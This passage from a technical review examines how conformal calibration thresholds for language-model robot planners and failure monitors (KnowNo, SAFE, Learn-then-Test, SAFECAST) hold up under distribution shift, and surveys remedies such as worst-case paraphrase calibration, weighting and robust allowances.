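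In the paraphrase study, constant errors seem to have caused most of OpenVLA's drop in success. Li and colleagues sampled four movements for a reworded instruction and used the one closest to the others, which reduces random error. This raised success from 47.6 to 58 per cent, compared with 85.6 per cent for the original wording. Combining predictions from three different paraphrases gave only 53.2 per cent, so those predictions seem to share much of their error.

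OpenVLA's confidence was also a weak guide to which wording would work best. When the policy could choose at each step between the training sentence and three paraphrases, the training sentence, which worked best, had the highest confidence only 37 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent by chance.

Policies may also fail confidently by repeating movements they learned in training. Raghavan and colleagues changed some instructions to request a different goal in the same scene. Their best policy achieved the new goal in 31 per cent of runs but completed the old task in 45 per cent. They didn't report the policy's confidence in these runs, but one would expect its predictions to agree on a familiar movement. Lee and Har describe a similar failure in which π0.5 picked up a bowl and put it where the plate used to be. Their method raised an alarm in that case, so such errors can sometimes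 be detected.

A planner can also be rightly confident in an action that then fails physically, for example because the robot's grip slips. No threshold on the planner's choice of action could prevent this kind of failure.

Better confidence estimates may help with the other cases. Zollo and Zemel (2025), in *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, found that policies' estimates of their chances of success were often inaccurate. They propose averaging confidence over several phrasings of the instruction and rescaling it separately for each part of the movement. This could make the estimates more accurate without improving the movement. *CalVLA* (2026) instead trains the policy's confidence on whether its past attempts succeeded. The resulting estimates separated failures from successes better than several alternatives, but the policy completed fewer tasks on average.

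## What happens to conformal thresholds when they are tested under shift?

Conformal thresholds often miss their targets when a robot faces unfamiliar tasks, but nearly all the evidence comes from failure monitors rather than planners. A brief literature search found no study that measured the coverage of a planner like KnowNo after rewording its instructions, changing its images or attacking it, though one may exist. The closest result for a planner comes from *CoFineLLM*, which kept the calibrated threshold and changed the objects and the grid.

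### A planner in an unfamiliar grid world

This test measures both coverage and help. The researchers calibrated two fine-tuned planners for 95 per cent coverage in the original grid world, a 6 × 6 floor with keys, balls, boxes and doors. They then gave the planners 80 missions of the same four kinds as before, such as putting one object next to another, on a 3 × 5 grid with traffic cones, fire hydrants and cars in six colours.

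| Planner | Grid | Coverage | Steps with help | Missions with no question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | original | 98.7% | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | new | 95.1% | 11.7% | 58.9% |
| *CoFineLLM* | original | 98.7% | 9.7% | 49.8% |
| *CoFineLLM* | new | 98.1% | 6.0% | 71.7% |

Both planners' coverage stayed above the 95 per cent target. The ordinary planner's coverage fell by 3.6 percentage points, but it had started 3.7 points above the target. The same drop from exactly 95 per cent would have left coverage at about 91 per cent. With 80 missions, a measured coverage near 95 per cent has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance could explain part of the drop and part of *CoFineLLM*'s lead.

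The new missions were probably easier in one respect, because the new grid has 15 cells and the old floor has 36. Routes are therefore shorter, and a mission with fewer steps has fewer chances of a bad step. The larger share of missions with no question is consistent with this. The smaller grid may have hidden some of the harm done by the unfamiliar objects.

The planner reads a text description of the grid, so the test involved no camera images. The researchers changed the objects but not the phrasing of the missions. A wheeled robot with an arm also carried out plans in a miniature street, such as putting a fire hydrant next to a red car, but the paper gives no success rate for this demonstration.

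### How SAFE sets its alarm threshold

A failure monitor scores a robot policy for signs of failure as it runs and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Researchers have tested several monitors with conformal thresholds on tasks absent from the calibration data. These tests are imperfect evidence about planners, because monitors have no list of options and their errors are false alarms and missed failures. But the same ranking argument justifies their thresholds and KnowNo's.

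*SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) presents a monitor meant to work on many tasks, including new ones. At each step, a small neural network computes a failure score from the policy's internal activity. Gu and colleagues trained the network on successful and failed runs of several tasks, with one label per run.

A normal score can change during a run. In one version of SAFE the score is a running total, so it is higher after 100 steps than after ten even when nothing is wrong. A fixed threshold would be too lenient early in the run or too strict later. SAFE therefore uses a threshold that varies with time, known as a functional conformal band. Let sₜ be the score at time t, μₜ the average score of successful runs at that time, and wₜ a measure of their spread. Each successful calibration run i receives one number, its largest deviation from the average:

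Dᵢ = maxₜ (sₜ − μₜ) / wₜ.

The software picks one of these deviations, D̂, by the same ranking rule that KnowNo applies to its nonconformity scores. The monitor raises an alarm as soon as

sₜ > μₜ + D̂ wₜ.

A run stays within the band from start to finish exactly when its largest deviation is at most D̂. So if a new successful run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, and the average and spread were fixed beforehand, it causes a false alarm with probability at most ε. KnowNo likewise reduces a whole task to its worst step.

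This argument covers only successful runs, because only they supply the deviations, so it places no limit on missed failures. If the scores were unrelated to how a run turns out, a monitor with a target of 10 per cent would raise an alarm in about 10 per cent of successful runs and about 10 per cent of failed ones. It would miss about nine failures in ten and still meet the guarantee. KnowNo's guarantee, by contrast, limits the dangerous error but not the number of unnecessary questions.

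Gu and colleagues tested the band on tasks held out of both training and calibration. They used five combinations of policy and test environment, with one random split of the tasks for each. The false-alarm rate was close to the target in two combinations and above it in the other three. None of the other monitors they tested met the target in all five either.

SAFE's scores still helped distinguish failed runs from successful ones on the new tasks. In simulation, the running-total version had an average AUROC of 0.81 on the tasks it was trained on and 0.78 on new ones. Gu and colleagues compared all runs of a task over the same length of time, so failed runs did not score higher just because they lasted longer. On a real robot arm, the drop was much larger, from 0.87 to 0.64.

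Later monitors have kept the conformal band. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) trains its network on labels for individual moments instead of whole runs, but like SAFE it calibrates on successful runs of familiar tasks, so its guarantee has the same limits.

### False alarms on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports how often conformal thresholds met their targets. Its monitor, VLA-TuG, also reads a policy's internal activity. In failed runs, the researchers train it only on the part before the failure, so that it learns to predict failures. The calibration tests used NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 policy on 218 simulated tasks.

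They repeated the experiment 14 times. Three repetitions held out one set of 43 tasks, and another three held out a set of 56 tasks that combined familiar skills and objects in new ways. The other eight each held out an entire skill, such as pushing a button or stacking objects. In every repetition, they trained the monitor and set its threshold on the remaining tasks, then measured false alarms on new runs of those tasks and on runs of the held-out ones.

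One of the calibration methods, max-conformal, is close to KnowNo's. It takes the highest failure score from each successful calibration run and uses the same ranking rule to choose one as a fixed threshold. On seen tasks, this threshold met its false-alarm target in 8 to 10 of the 14 repetitions, depending on the target.

Podolinsky and colleagues treat this as a weakness of the method, but a marginal guarantee limits only the average false-alarm rate over calibration sets. That average was close to the target or below it, for instance 19.2 per cent with a 20 per cent target.

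The calibration sets contained 66 to 90 successful runs. With 80 runs and a 20 per cent target, the Beta formula gives the threshold's false-alarm rate a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points between calibration sets. Measuring that rate on another 80 successful runs adds a sampling error of about 4.5 points. Together these give an expected standard deviation of 6.3 points, not far from the 7.2 that Podolinsky and colleagues observed. Because the average rate is just below the target and the spread is so wide, somewhat under half of the repetitions should exceed the target. A max-conformal monitor could guard against this with a stricter calibration level, as KnowNo does.

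On unseen tasks, even the average false-alarm rate exceeded the target. It was 37.2 per cent with the 20 per cent target, which only 3 of the 14 repetitions met, and 56.9 per cent with a 30 per cent target, which none met. SAFE's time-varying band, which Podolinsky and colleagues also tried, met its target on unseen tasks in at most 5 of the 14 repetitions.

The monitor also caught fewer failures in time on unseen tasks. With the 20 per cent target, it raised the alarm at or before failure in 61.8 per cent of failed runs, compared with 72.9 per cent on seen tasks. Moving the threshold can reduce either false alarms or missed failures only by increasing the other, so when both increase, the scores themselves have become less informative.

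### Testing a threshold before using it

The third calibration method, Learn-then-Test, by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, treats each possible threshold as a hypothesis and accepts only those that pass a statistical test on the calibration runs. Podolinsky and colleagues use it to control two rates together. At most a fraction ε of successful runs may trigger an alarm, and at least a fraction β of failed runs must trigger one by the time of failure. The second limit requires failed runs in the calibration set and a failure time for each. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash estimated these times from videos.

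Take a false-alarm limit of 20 per cent and 80 successful calibration runs. A threshold whose true false-alarm rate was 20 per cent would produce 16 false alarms on average. The probability that it would produce 6 or fewer is

P(Binomial(80, 0.20) ≤ 6) ≈ 0.0018.

If a threshold has caused only 6 false alarms, its true false-alarm rate is very probably below 20 per cent. The software makes the same calculation for failures that the threshold missed or caught too late, and the threshold must pass both tests.

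The pass mark has to allow for the number of thresholds tested, since a bad one could pass by luck. Podolinsky and colleagues accept a 10 per cent risk of approving at least one bad threshold. Their software works through a list of 181 thresholds from 40 starting points, and each series of tests stops at the first threshold that fails. They divide the risk equally among the 40 series, so the pass mark is 0.0025. In the example, a threshold passes with up to 6 false alarms. If they had tested a single threshold chosen in advance, the pass mark could have been 0.10, and the threshold would have passed with up to 10 false alarms.

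The software picks the approved threshold that caught the most calibration failures in time. If it approves none, it abstains, and the owner learns that the monitor can't support the requested limits. With a probability of at least 90 per cent, every threshold approved using the actual calibration set meets both limits on runs that are exchangeable with the calibration runs.

The next table counts the repetitions in which each method met its false-alarm target. For Learn-then-Test, the last two columns include only the repetitions in which it approved a threshold.

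| Target | Max-conformal, seen tasks | Max-conformal, unseen tasks | Learn-then-Test, approved | Learn-then-Test, seen tasks | Learn-then-Test, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 0 of 14 | – | – |
| 15% | 8 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
| 20% | 8 of 14 | 3 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| 25% | 8 of 14 | 1 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| 30% | 8 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 7 of 7 | 6 of 7 |
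| 40% | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| 50% | 10 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 10 of 14 | 10 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

For false-alarm targets from 15 to 50 per cent, Learn-then-Test met the target on unseen tasks in 40 to 86 per cent of the repetitions where it approved a threshold, while max-conformal did so in at most 21 per cent of its repetitions. Podolinsky and colleagues highlight this contrast, but it leaves out the 10 per cent target, where max-conformal succeeded half the time and Learn-then-Test approved no threshold. A target that low is hard to certify because, with 80 successful calibration runs, a threshold can pass only if it caused at most one false alarm.

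Learn-then-Test abstained in 4 to 7 of the 14 repetitions at the other targets. If abstentions count as failures, it delivered a working monitor for unseen tasks in only 4 to 6 of the 14. The number of abstentions depends partly on how the researchers chose β. For each false-alarm limit, they report the highest β that the method could certify in at least half of the repetitions. A lower β would probably have led to fewer abstentions.

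Even so, the certified limits on missed failures were loose. With false alarms limited to 20 per cent, β was 35 per cent, so up to 65 per cent of failures could occur without a timely warning. In practice, the monitor gave a timely warning in 58 per cent of failed runs on seen tasks and 37 per cent on unseen ones.

### Did Learn-then-Test find better thresholds or just stricter ones?

Most of Learn-then-Test's advantage under shift seems to come from its stricter threshold. With a 20 per cent limit, it produced false alarms in 10.4 per cent of successful runs on seen tasks, so the rate could rise by half on unseen tasks and still meet the limit. A max-conformal threshold with a 10 per cent target behaves almost identically, as do other pairs of Learn-then-Test and max-conformal thresholds.

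| Method and target | False alarms, seen tasks | False alarms, unseen tasks | Failures caught in time, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn-then-Test, 20% | 10.4% | 15.5% | 37.0% |
| Max-conformal, 10% | 9.3% | 15.6% | 35.3% |
| Learn-then-Test, 30% | 15.2% | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| Max-conformal, 15% | 14.2% | 25.8% | 50.7% |
| Learn-then-Test, 50% | 31.1% | 59.2% | 77.6% |
| Max-conformal, 30% | 28.6% | 56.9% | 77.3% |

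The comparison is rough because the Learn-then-Test averages exclude the repetitions in which the method abstained. Still, the results are close enough to suggest that an owner who wants at most 20 per cent false alarms on unfamiliar tasks could get similar protection by calibrating for 10 per cent. The planners in the grid-world test also withstood their shift because they had more coverage than they needed. But nobody knows in advance how large a margin the next shift will require.

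Fourteen repetitions are too few to measure any of these success rates well. Six successes out of seven is 86 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 42 to over 99 per cent. For three out of 14, it runs from 5 to 51 per cent. The true uncertainty is larger, because these intervals treat the repetitions as independent. The first six repetitions used only two sets of unseen tasks, so all 14 cover just ten sets. Podolinsky and colleagues describe the shares as trends rather than precise rates. The rise in the average false-alarm rate from 19 to 37 per cent is firmer evidence, because it doesn't depend on whether each repetition fell above or below a cutoff.

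These calibration results all come from simulation. Podolinsky and colleagues also tested the monitor on a real arm, but each calibration set contained only 12 to 14 successful runs. With so few runs, Learn-then-Test could certify both kinds of limit in fewer than half of the repetitions.

Limits on both kinds of error do have a practical use, because they show how far an owner can trust an alarm. If a share π of all runs fail, then

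P(failure | alarm) ≥ πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)ε).

In the simulations, about 58 per cent of runs failed, so with β = 0.35 and ε = 0.20, at least 70 per cent of alarms should be real. For a robot that fails in 5 per cent of its runs, the same limits guarantee only that at least 8 per cent of alarms are real. The owner of such a robot might soon start to ignore the monitor.

### Adding reworded and altered runs

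In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tried to prepare SAFE's monitor for shifts by giving it examples of them. They placed extra objects in the scene, reworded the instruction, or did both, and then reran the policy. For example, they changed "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl" to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl", or kept the original instruction and put a plush toy beside the cube.

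The experiments compared four configurations. The original SAFE used only unaltered runs. The second added altered runs to the monitor's training data, the third added them to its calibration data, and the full SAFECAST added them to both. The simulated tests covered π0 (an earlier model in the same family as π0.5) and OpenVLA, with 2,406 runs each on a benchmark of altered scenes. The real tests used a robot arm with π0 and a variant called π0-FAST.

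Rajaprakash and colleagues measure detection with the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures the monitor catches. A perfect monitor scores 1. The table averages F1 over nine targets from 10 to 90 per cent. Its last row shows a monitor that raises an alarm in every run.

| Configuration | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real | π0-FAST, real |
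|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 0.713 | 0.859 | 0.409 | 0.748 |
| Altered runs in training | 0.752 | 0.869 | 0.584 | 0.811 |
| Altered runs in calibration | 0.737 | 0.863 | 0.448 | 0.753 |
| Altered runs in both | 0.753 | 0.873 | 0.541 | 0.805 |
| Alarm in every run | 0.527 | 0.831 | 0.732 | 0.765 |

Using altered runs improved F1 in every setting, and most of the gain came from training on them. But for π0 on the real arm, all four configurations had a lower F1 than a detector that raises an alarm in every run. Frequent alarms score well on F1 when failures are common, and about 58 per cent of those runs failed.

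### Better detection is not restored coverage

A monitor can separate failures from successes perfectly and still have the wrong threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.3, and the highest score is below 0.3 in every successful run and above 0.6 in every failed run. If an unfamiliar scene raises all the scores by 0.35, every failure still scores higher than every success, but the monitor now raises a false alarm in every successful run. Checking whether coverage has been restored therefore requires comparing the false-alarm rate with its target.

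The SAFECAST appendix doesn't list false-alarm rates, but for π0 in simulation they can be worked out from other figures. Rajaprakash and colleagues report that nearly every version of the monitor caught all of π0's failures in simulation, whatever the target. The F1 score then depends only on the number of false alarms. With 860 failed and 1,546 successful runs,

false-alarm rate = (860 / 1,546) × (2/F1 − 2).

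At a 10 per cent target, SAFE's F1 was 0.807, which gives a false-alarm rate of about 27 per cent. The other values can be derived from F1 in the same way.

| Target | SAFE | Altered runs in training | Altered runs in calibration | Altered runs in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27% | 15% | 15% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 22% | 23% | 20% |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | 33% | 28% |

A second set of published figures supports these estimates. Rajaprakash and colleagues report the area under the curve of detections against false alarms, but only between their lowest and highest targets. If a monitor catches every failure, this area equals the false-alarm rate at the highest target minus the rate at the lowest. The F1 scores imply areas of 0.33 for SAFE and 0.45 for SAFECAST, which match the published areas to two decimal places.

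The area scores for simulated π0 therefore reflect the range of false-alarm rates, not how well the monitor separates failures from successes. They aren't comparable with the AUROCs of other monitors, and a value below 0.5 doesn't mean the monitor is worse than chance.

In this setting, altered runs brought the false-alarm rate much closer to its target. The full method's rate was on target or slightly below for targets of 20 and 30 per cent, and about three points above for a target of 10 per cent. This is encouraging, but it comes from one policy on one benchmark. Rajaprakash and colleagues state that SAFECAST doesn't restore the formal guarantee under arbitrary shifts, and they don't assume that altered and unaltered runs are exchangeable. The false-alarm rates in the other three settings can't be recovered from the published scores.

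The real-arm results for π0 allow a rough estimate of how many failures the monitor missed. At a 10 per cent false-alarm target, SAFE's F1 was 0.169. Since 58 per cent of runs failed, this means the monitor caught only about 9 to 16 per cent of failures, whatever its actual false-alarm rate. The full SAFECAST method's F1 of 0.303 implies about 18 to 31 per cent. These ranges are approximate because they treat the average over 30 random splits as a single result. The monitor may have met its false-alarm target in these tests, but it would still have missed most failures.

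A monitor for a real robot arm can be trained in simulation. Rajaprakash and colleagues did this, then calibrated the monitor on altered runs of the real arm, and its average F1 was 0.523, compared with 0.478 when they trained and calibrated it on the small set of real runs.

Rajaprakash and colleagues also tried changes in lighting and table texture, instructions in the passive voice, and instructions such as "do not place it anywhere except on the plate". Monitors trained on all of these alterations together generally had lower F1 scores than those trained only on extra objects and simple paraphrases.

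## Can calibration be changed to cover expected shifts?

Altered runs brought SAFECAST's false-alarm rates closer to their targets but didn't restore the guarantee. For some shifts, an owner can restore it by changing the calibration cases, their weights, or the level at which the software sets the threshold. Each remedy requires some advance knowledge of the shift: examples of it, the ratio of new to old probabilities, or a limit on its size.

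### Calibrating on reworded instructions

If the owner can sample rewordings as they will occur in deployment, the simplest remedy is to replace each calibration instruction with one random rewording. This makes the calibration cases and the new case exchangeable again, so the ordinary proof applies. Coverage holds on average over rewordings, so it may still be low for an awkward one.

Ten rewordings of each of 400 scenarios don't give the owner 4,000 exchangeable cases. Rewordings of one instruction tend to have similar scores, so the resulting threshold's coverage would be less certain than the formula for 4,000 cases implies.

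A stricter calibration covers a whole list of rewordings at once. Suppose a program writes m versions of every instruction, all with the same correct action. Let xᵢʲ be version j of calibration scenario i, and give the scenario the score of its worst version:

κᵢ = 1 − minⱼ f(xᵢʲ, yᵢ).

If the model's confidence in the right option is 0.93, 0.71 and 0.35 for three versions of a scenario, the scenario's score is 0.65. The software then calculates q̂ from the N scenario scores by the usual rule.

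For a new scenario, the same program writes m versions x′ʲ, and κ′ is the score of the worst one. If the scenarios are exchangeable and the program treats them all alike, the N + 1 worst scores are exchangeable too. The right option passes the threshold for every version exactly when it passes for the worst one, so

P(y′ is in C(x′ʲ) for every j) = P(κ′ ≤ q̂) ≥ 1 − ε.

Because this guarantee covers all m versions together, it holds even if an adversary who knows the model, the threshold and the full list picks the version that the planner handles worst. All the extra computation happens during calibration, since the robot scores only the version it receives.

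KnowNo similarly scores a task by its worst step, and an owner can combine the two methods by taking the lowest confidence over all steps and versions. The argument also works for images, such as when the owner photographs every calibration scene at five brightness levels. However, KnowNo generates new candidate steps for each prompt, so somebody has to label the correct option separately for each version.

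S-ATLAS, the robot-team planner by Wang and colleagues, has an uncertain team try different orders of robots, which risks favouring confident mistakes. The same calibration could remove this risk. If the owner scored each calibration mission by its worst result over all the orders the team may try, the guarantee would hold whichever order the team kept.

### What the list leaves out

The proof does not cover an adversary who can use versions beyond the m. Suppose calibration on ten versions gives exactly 85 per cent coverage across all ten together, and misses are independent between versions. Each version alone then has about 98.4 per cent coverage. In about 80 per cent of scenarios, an adversary who can draw 100 versions from the same program finds at least one that defeats the planner.

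A phrasing that the program would never write can be even worse. If a language model writes polite, grammatical paraphrases but the robot's owner mumbles half-sentences, the calibration scores contain no information about the mumbling. An attack program can supply the versions, but the owner must run the same attack with the same effort on the calibration scenarios.

The program must also preserve the meaning. About a third of the paraphrases that a researcher checked for the OpenVLA tests did not. An unnoticed change of meaning during calibration makes a correct answer from the model look wrong, which raises the threshold and makes the robot ask more often.

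Even good paraphrases can enlarge the prediction sets. If misses on the ten versions are independent, the threshold has to cover 98.4 per cent of single versions instead of 85 per cent. As with an overconfident model, the lower confidence cut-off could make the robot ask questions even about precise instructions. A planner that gives the right option the same confidence for all ten versions needs no larger sets, so training the planner on varied wording could limit the increase.

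### Weighting the calibration cases

Sometimes the calibration data contain the same kinds of instruction the robot will receive, but in different proportions. In 2019 Tibshirani and colleagues proposed weighted conformal prediction for this situation. The method assumes covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its right answer does not.

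The weight of an input is its likelihood ratio:

w(x) = probability of x in deployment / probability of x in calibration.

For continuous inputs, probability densities replace the probabilities. The software gives calibration case i the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / [ Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x′) ],

where the sum runs over the calibration cases and x′ is the new input. It then goes through the calibration scores from smallest to largest, adding up the shares, and stops when the total reaches 1 − ε. The score at that point is the threshold. The new case keeps its own share, which the software treats as belonging to an infinitely high score. When all the weights are equal, each share is 1/(N + 1) and the rule picks the same rank as before.

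The proof differs from the original only in the step that relied on every case being equally likely to be the new one. If we know the N + 1 cases but not their order, any of them could be the new one. An arrangement with case i in the new position has probability equal to the product of all N + 1 cases' probabilities under the calibration distribution, multiplied by w(xᵢ). That product is the same for every arrangement, so the probability that case i is the new one is proportional to w(xᵢ). The new score is therefore at or below the threshold with probability at least 1 − ε.

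In the earlier example, a robot moves from homes where one instruction in ten contains "receptacle" to a home where half do, and its coverage without weights falls from 85 to about 74 per cent. A "receptacle" instruction has a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5, and any other instruction has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Each "receptacle" case counts nine times as much as any other, which brings average coverage back to at least 85 per cent.

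Weighting the calibration cases makes the threshold less stable. A common rule of thumb for the effective number of cases is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For 400 calibration cases, 40 of them with "receptacle", the effective number is 144.

Very large weights make the method useless. With a total calibration weight of 400 and a target of 85 per cent, a new input with a weight above about 71 makes up more than 15 per cent of the combined total. The threshold is then infinite, and the robot has to ask for help. If a word such as "basin" never appears in the calibration data, the ratio isn't finite.

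### Why the ratio is hard to estimate for text and images

In the "receptacle" example, the owner can find the likelihood ratio just by counting a word. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) points out that the ratio is much harder to find in high dimensions. Whole instructions and camera images are high-dimensional. Counting doesn't help with long instructions because almost every one is unique.

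A common workaround is to train a classifier to tell calibration inputs from unlabelled deployment inputs and use its odds as the weights. But if the inputs are images of two different kitchens, the classifier might separate them perfectly by the wallpaper. It would then give the calibration inputs weights near zero and the deployment inputs very large weights, so the robot would constantly ask for help even if the wallpaper had no effect on the planner.

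Wang, Kuang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Surface Statistics* that similar prompts and shared words are often shallow proxies for what makes a language model's answer reliable. They say that even methods designed for domain shift, including one by Lin and colleagues (2025), rely mainly on surface features to compare or reweight cases.

Correct weights also fail if the meaning of an instruction changes. Suppose "the usual mug" meant the blue one in the calibration homes but means the red one in the new home. The words may be equally common in both, so every weight is 1, yet the right answer is different. Cauchois and colleagues cite the statistician Michael Jordan's view that pure covariate shift is no more plausible in practice than other shifts.

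### Allowing for any shift up to a given size

Cauchois and colleagues instead assume a limit on how far the score distribution can shift. They measure the shift with an f-divergence, which averages a convex function of the likelihood ratio. For a given limit, let g(β) be the lowest coverage that a threshold with coverage β on the old distribution can have on any distribution within the limit. The owner calibrates at the level β for which g(β) = 1 − ε.

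This level depends on the target and the distance, but not on the shape of the score distribution. Coverage depends only on whether a score is above or below the threshold, so finding the worst case involves only two outcomes, a hit and a miss.

The calculation is simplest when total variation distance d measures the shift, because the earlier bound then gives g(β) = β − d. To keep 85 per cent coverage after a shift of 0.05, the owner calibrates at 90 per cent. The next table applies this to 400 calibration cases. Its last column adds KnowNo's stricter requirement that 99 per cent of calibration sets give the promised coverage.

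| Distance allowed for | Calibration level | Rank of threshold, on average | Rank of threshold, for 99% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85% | 341 | 357 |
| 0.05 | 90% | 361 | 374 |
| 0.10 | 95% | 381 | 390 |
| 0.14 | 99% | 397 | none |
| 0.15 | 100% | none | none |

At a distance of 0.15, the calibration level reaches 100 per cent and no calibration score is a safe threshold. A shift of that size could reduce confidence in the right option to zero in 15 per cent of cases, which is all the error the target allows. The only set with guaranteed coverage then contains every option, so the robot always asks for help. Aolaritei and colleagues show that this happens whenever the distance is at least as large as the target error rate.

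Underestimating the distance reduces coverage by a limited amount. If the owner allows for 0.05 and the real distance is 0.08, coverage is still at least 82 per cent.

Aolaritei and colleagues also give the threshold for shifts in which every score may move by up to s and a share ρ of cases may change arbitrarily. For a target of 1 − ε, the software calibrates at 1 − ε + ρ and adds s to the threshold. With s = 0.05 and ρ = 0.02, an owner who wants 85 per cent would use the 87 per cent threshold and lower the confidence cut-off by another 0.05.

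The choice of distance can matter more than the amount of data. In the "receptacle" example, the total variation distance between the two mixes of instructions is 0.4, far too large for an informative set. Another common distance is the chi-square divergence r, half the average squared difference between the likelihood ratio and 1. Cauchois and colleagues give a formula for it:

g(β) = β − √(2rβ(1 − β)).

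Here r is about 0.89, which gives a calibration level of 98.9 per cent. The owner could keep a finite threshold, but the robot would ask about many more instructions than with the correct weights, which need no allowance. The chi-square divergence is less pessimistic because it strongly penalises turning rare cases into common ones. It also excludes inputs that were impossible before, so it can't cover a household where people start saying "basin".

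*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (2024) combines some of the advantages of both approaches. It treats changes in the inputs separately from changes in the relation between inputs and answers, and obtains smaller prediction sets than a single allowance for both kinds of change. Similarly, an owner could count how often people say "receptacle" and reserve the worst-case allowance for changes in what they mean by it.

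### Where does the distance come from?

The guarantee is only as reliable as the assumed distance, and Cauchois and colleagues call their method of choosing it heuristic. They look for parts of the calibration data where the scores are unusually high and pick a distance large enough to give the target coverage there. One version uses linear regression on the input features to find the direction in which the scores rise fastest, then checks coverage on slices of the data along that direction.

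For a household robot, the slices of the calibration data might contain the longest instructions or the most cluttered scenes. The reasoning is that if the data mix several groups, covering the hardest group also protects against that group becoming more common. Checking these slices can't reveal difficulties absent from the calibration data.

A designer can sometimes use a known physical change to calculate a limit on how far the distribution of scores will shift. Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift*, simulated a robot arm that moves a box past a human inspector. In the original runs, both horizontal coordinates of the box's starting position varied uniformly over a 20-centimetre range. The altered runs shifted both ranges by one centimetre. Each pair of ranges overlaps by 95 per cent, so the distance between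 the distributions of starting positions is 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10. Processing data can't increase this distance, so the distributions of scores differ by at most about 0.10 if nothing else changes and the analysis includes every run.

Zhao and colleagues kept only successful placements and used the scores of 800 original and 800 altered runs to estimate the distance. This estimate can test the theory, but an owner with 800 labelled runs from the new setting could calibrate on them instead. A distance estimate is more useful when only a few new runs are available, or when one limit must cover several future settings.

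### Does the allowance work in tests?

Zhao and colleagues also tested a monitor that predicts whether a simulated F-16 aircraft will stay above 60 feet. They calibrated it on 2,000 flights, then increased the standard deviation of the noise in the height from 3 to 3.5 feet. For a target coverage of 80 per cent and a distance limit of 0.142, they had to calibrate the monitor at about 94 per cent. Over 50 repetitions of 100 test flights each, the monitor reached the target only when calibrated at this higher level.

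Two more detailed versions of the monitor, which also show which condition is likely to fail and when, reached 80 per cent even without the allowance because they were already conservative. Their spare coverage offset the shift, as it did for failure monitors with strict thresholds.

The allowance usually exceeds the actual loss of coverage. For example, if a single prediction error is normally distributed and its standard deviation rises from 3 to 3.5, an upper limit set for 80 per cent coverage covers about 76.5 per cent, a loss of 3.5 percentage points. The total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.074, so the owner would calibrate at 87.4 per cent and get about 84 per cent coverage after the shift.

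Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on image classification with a 90 per cent coverage target, adding noise to images and changing up to 5 per cent of the labels. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, while their method and the chi-square method both maintained coverage. The two methods gave prediction sets of similar size on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but their method gave much smaller sets on handwritten digits.

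They also used wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations. Their smallest sets with 90 per cent coverage contained about seven of 182 possible classes. They found the right values of s and ρ by measuring coverage on the new photographs, which a robot's owner can't do before deployment, and they leave automatic estimation to future work. In the tests with added noise, the theoretical limit on s was too loose, so they used a smaller value that worked in practice. The results show that suitable values exist, but not that an owner would find them in advance.

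There is less evidence of this kind for language-model planners. Wang and colleagues suggest calibration over an f-divergence to relax S-ATLAS's assumption that calibration and test missions come from the same distribution, but only in a short remark.

### Measuring the conditions and calibrating for them

A large allowance is less necessary if the robot can measure what has changed. Rahaman and colleagues tested this on a simulated vehicle that must avoid two moving obstacles. The vehicle observes how fast the obstacles move sideways. A generative model then produces synthetic calibration scores for that speed, and the planner adds a safety margin to cover the model's errors.

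The generative model was trained on five of ten environments, and the vehicle was tested in all ten with a 90 per cent coverage target. The planners used fixed calibration data, synthetic scores without a margin, or synthetic scores with a margin estimated in one of two ways. Only the planners with a margin met the coverage target in every environment. When the vehicle planned its route once and didn't correct it, both planners without a margin had safety violations. Regular replanning reduced collisions even when coverage was too low, so a safe run doesn't prove that the prediction regions were valid.

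The method was fast enough for this vehicle. Planning alone took about 42 milliseconds per step, and less than half a second with 500 to 1,000 synthetic scores.

Estimating the margin still required data. When a condition has none, Rahaman and colleagues borrow data from the most similar conditions they have seen. This is reasonable for sideways speed because it is a single number and most of the unfamiliar environments lay between two familiar ones. A kitchen robot could similarly keep separate thresholds for bright and dim rooms, but it's less clear what it would measure to place a new way of speaking between two familiar ones.

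### Scores that hold up better under shift

*Beyond Surface Statistics* leaves the calibration procedure alone and changes the score. Its method, Layerwise CP, looks inside the language model. For each sampled answer y to a question x, the software reads off the probabilities that every layer would assign to the answer's words, with and without the question in the prompt. The information at layer ℓ is

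I(ℓ) = H(ℓ, y without x) − H(ℓ, y with x),

where H is the average negative log probability of the words. A positive value means that the question makes the answer more predictable at that layer. The software adds up the layers, rescales the totals to lie between 0 and 1 for each question, and averages the result with how often the model gave that answer. Ordinary conformal calibration follows.

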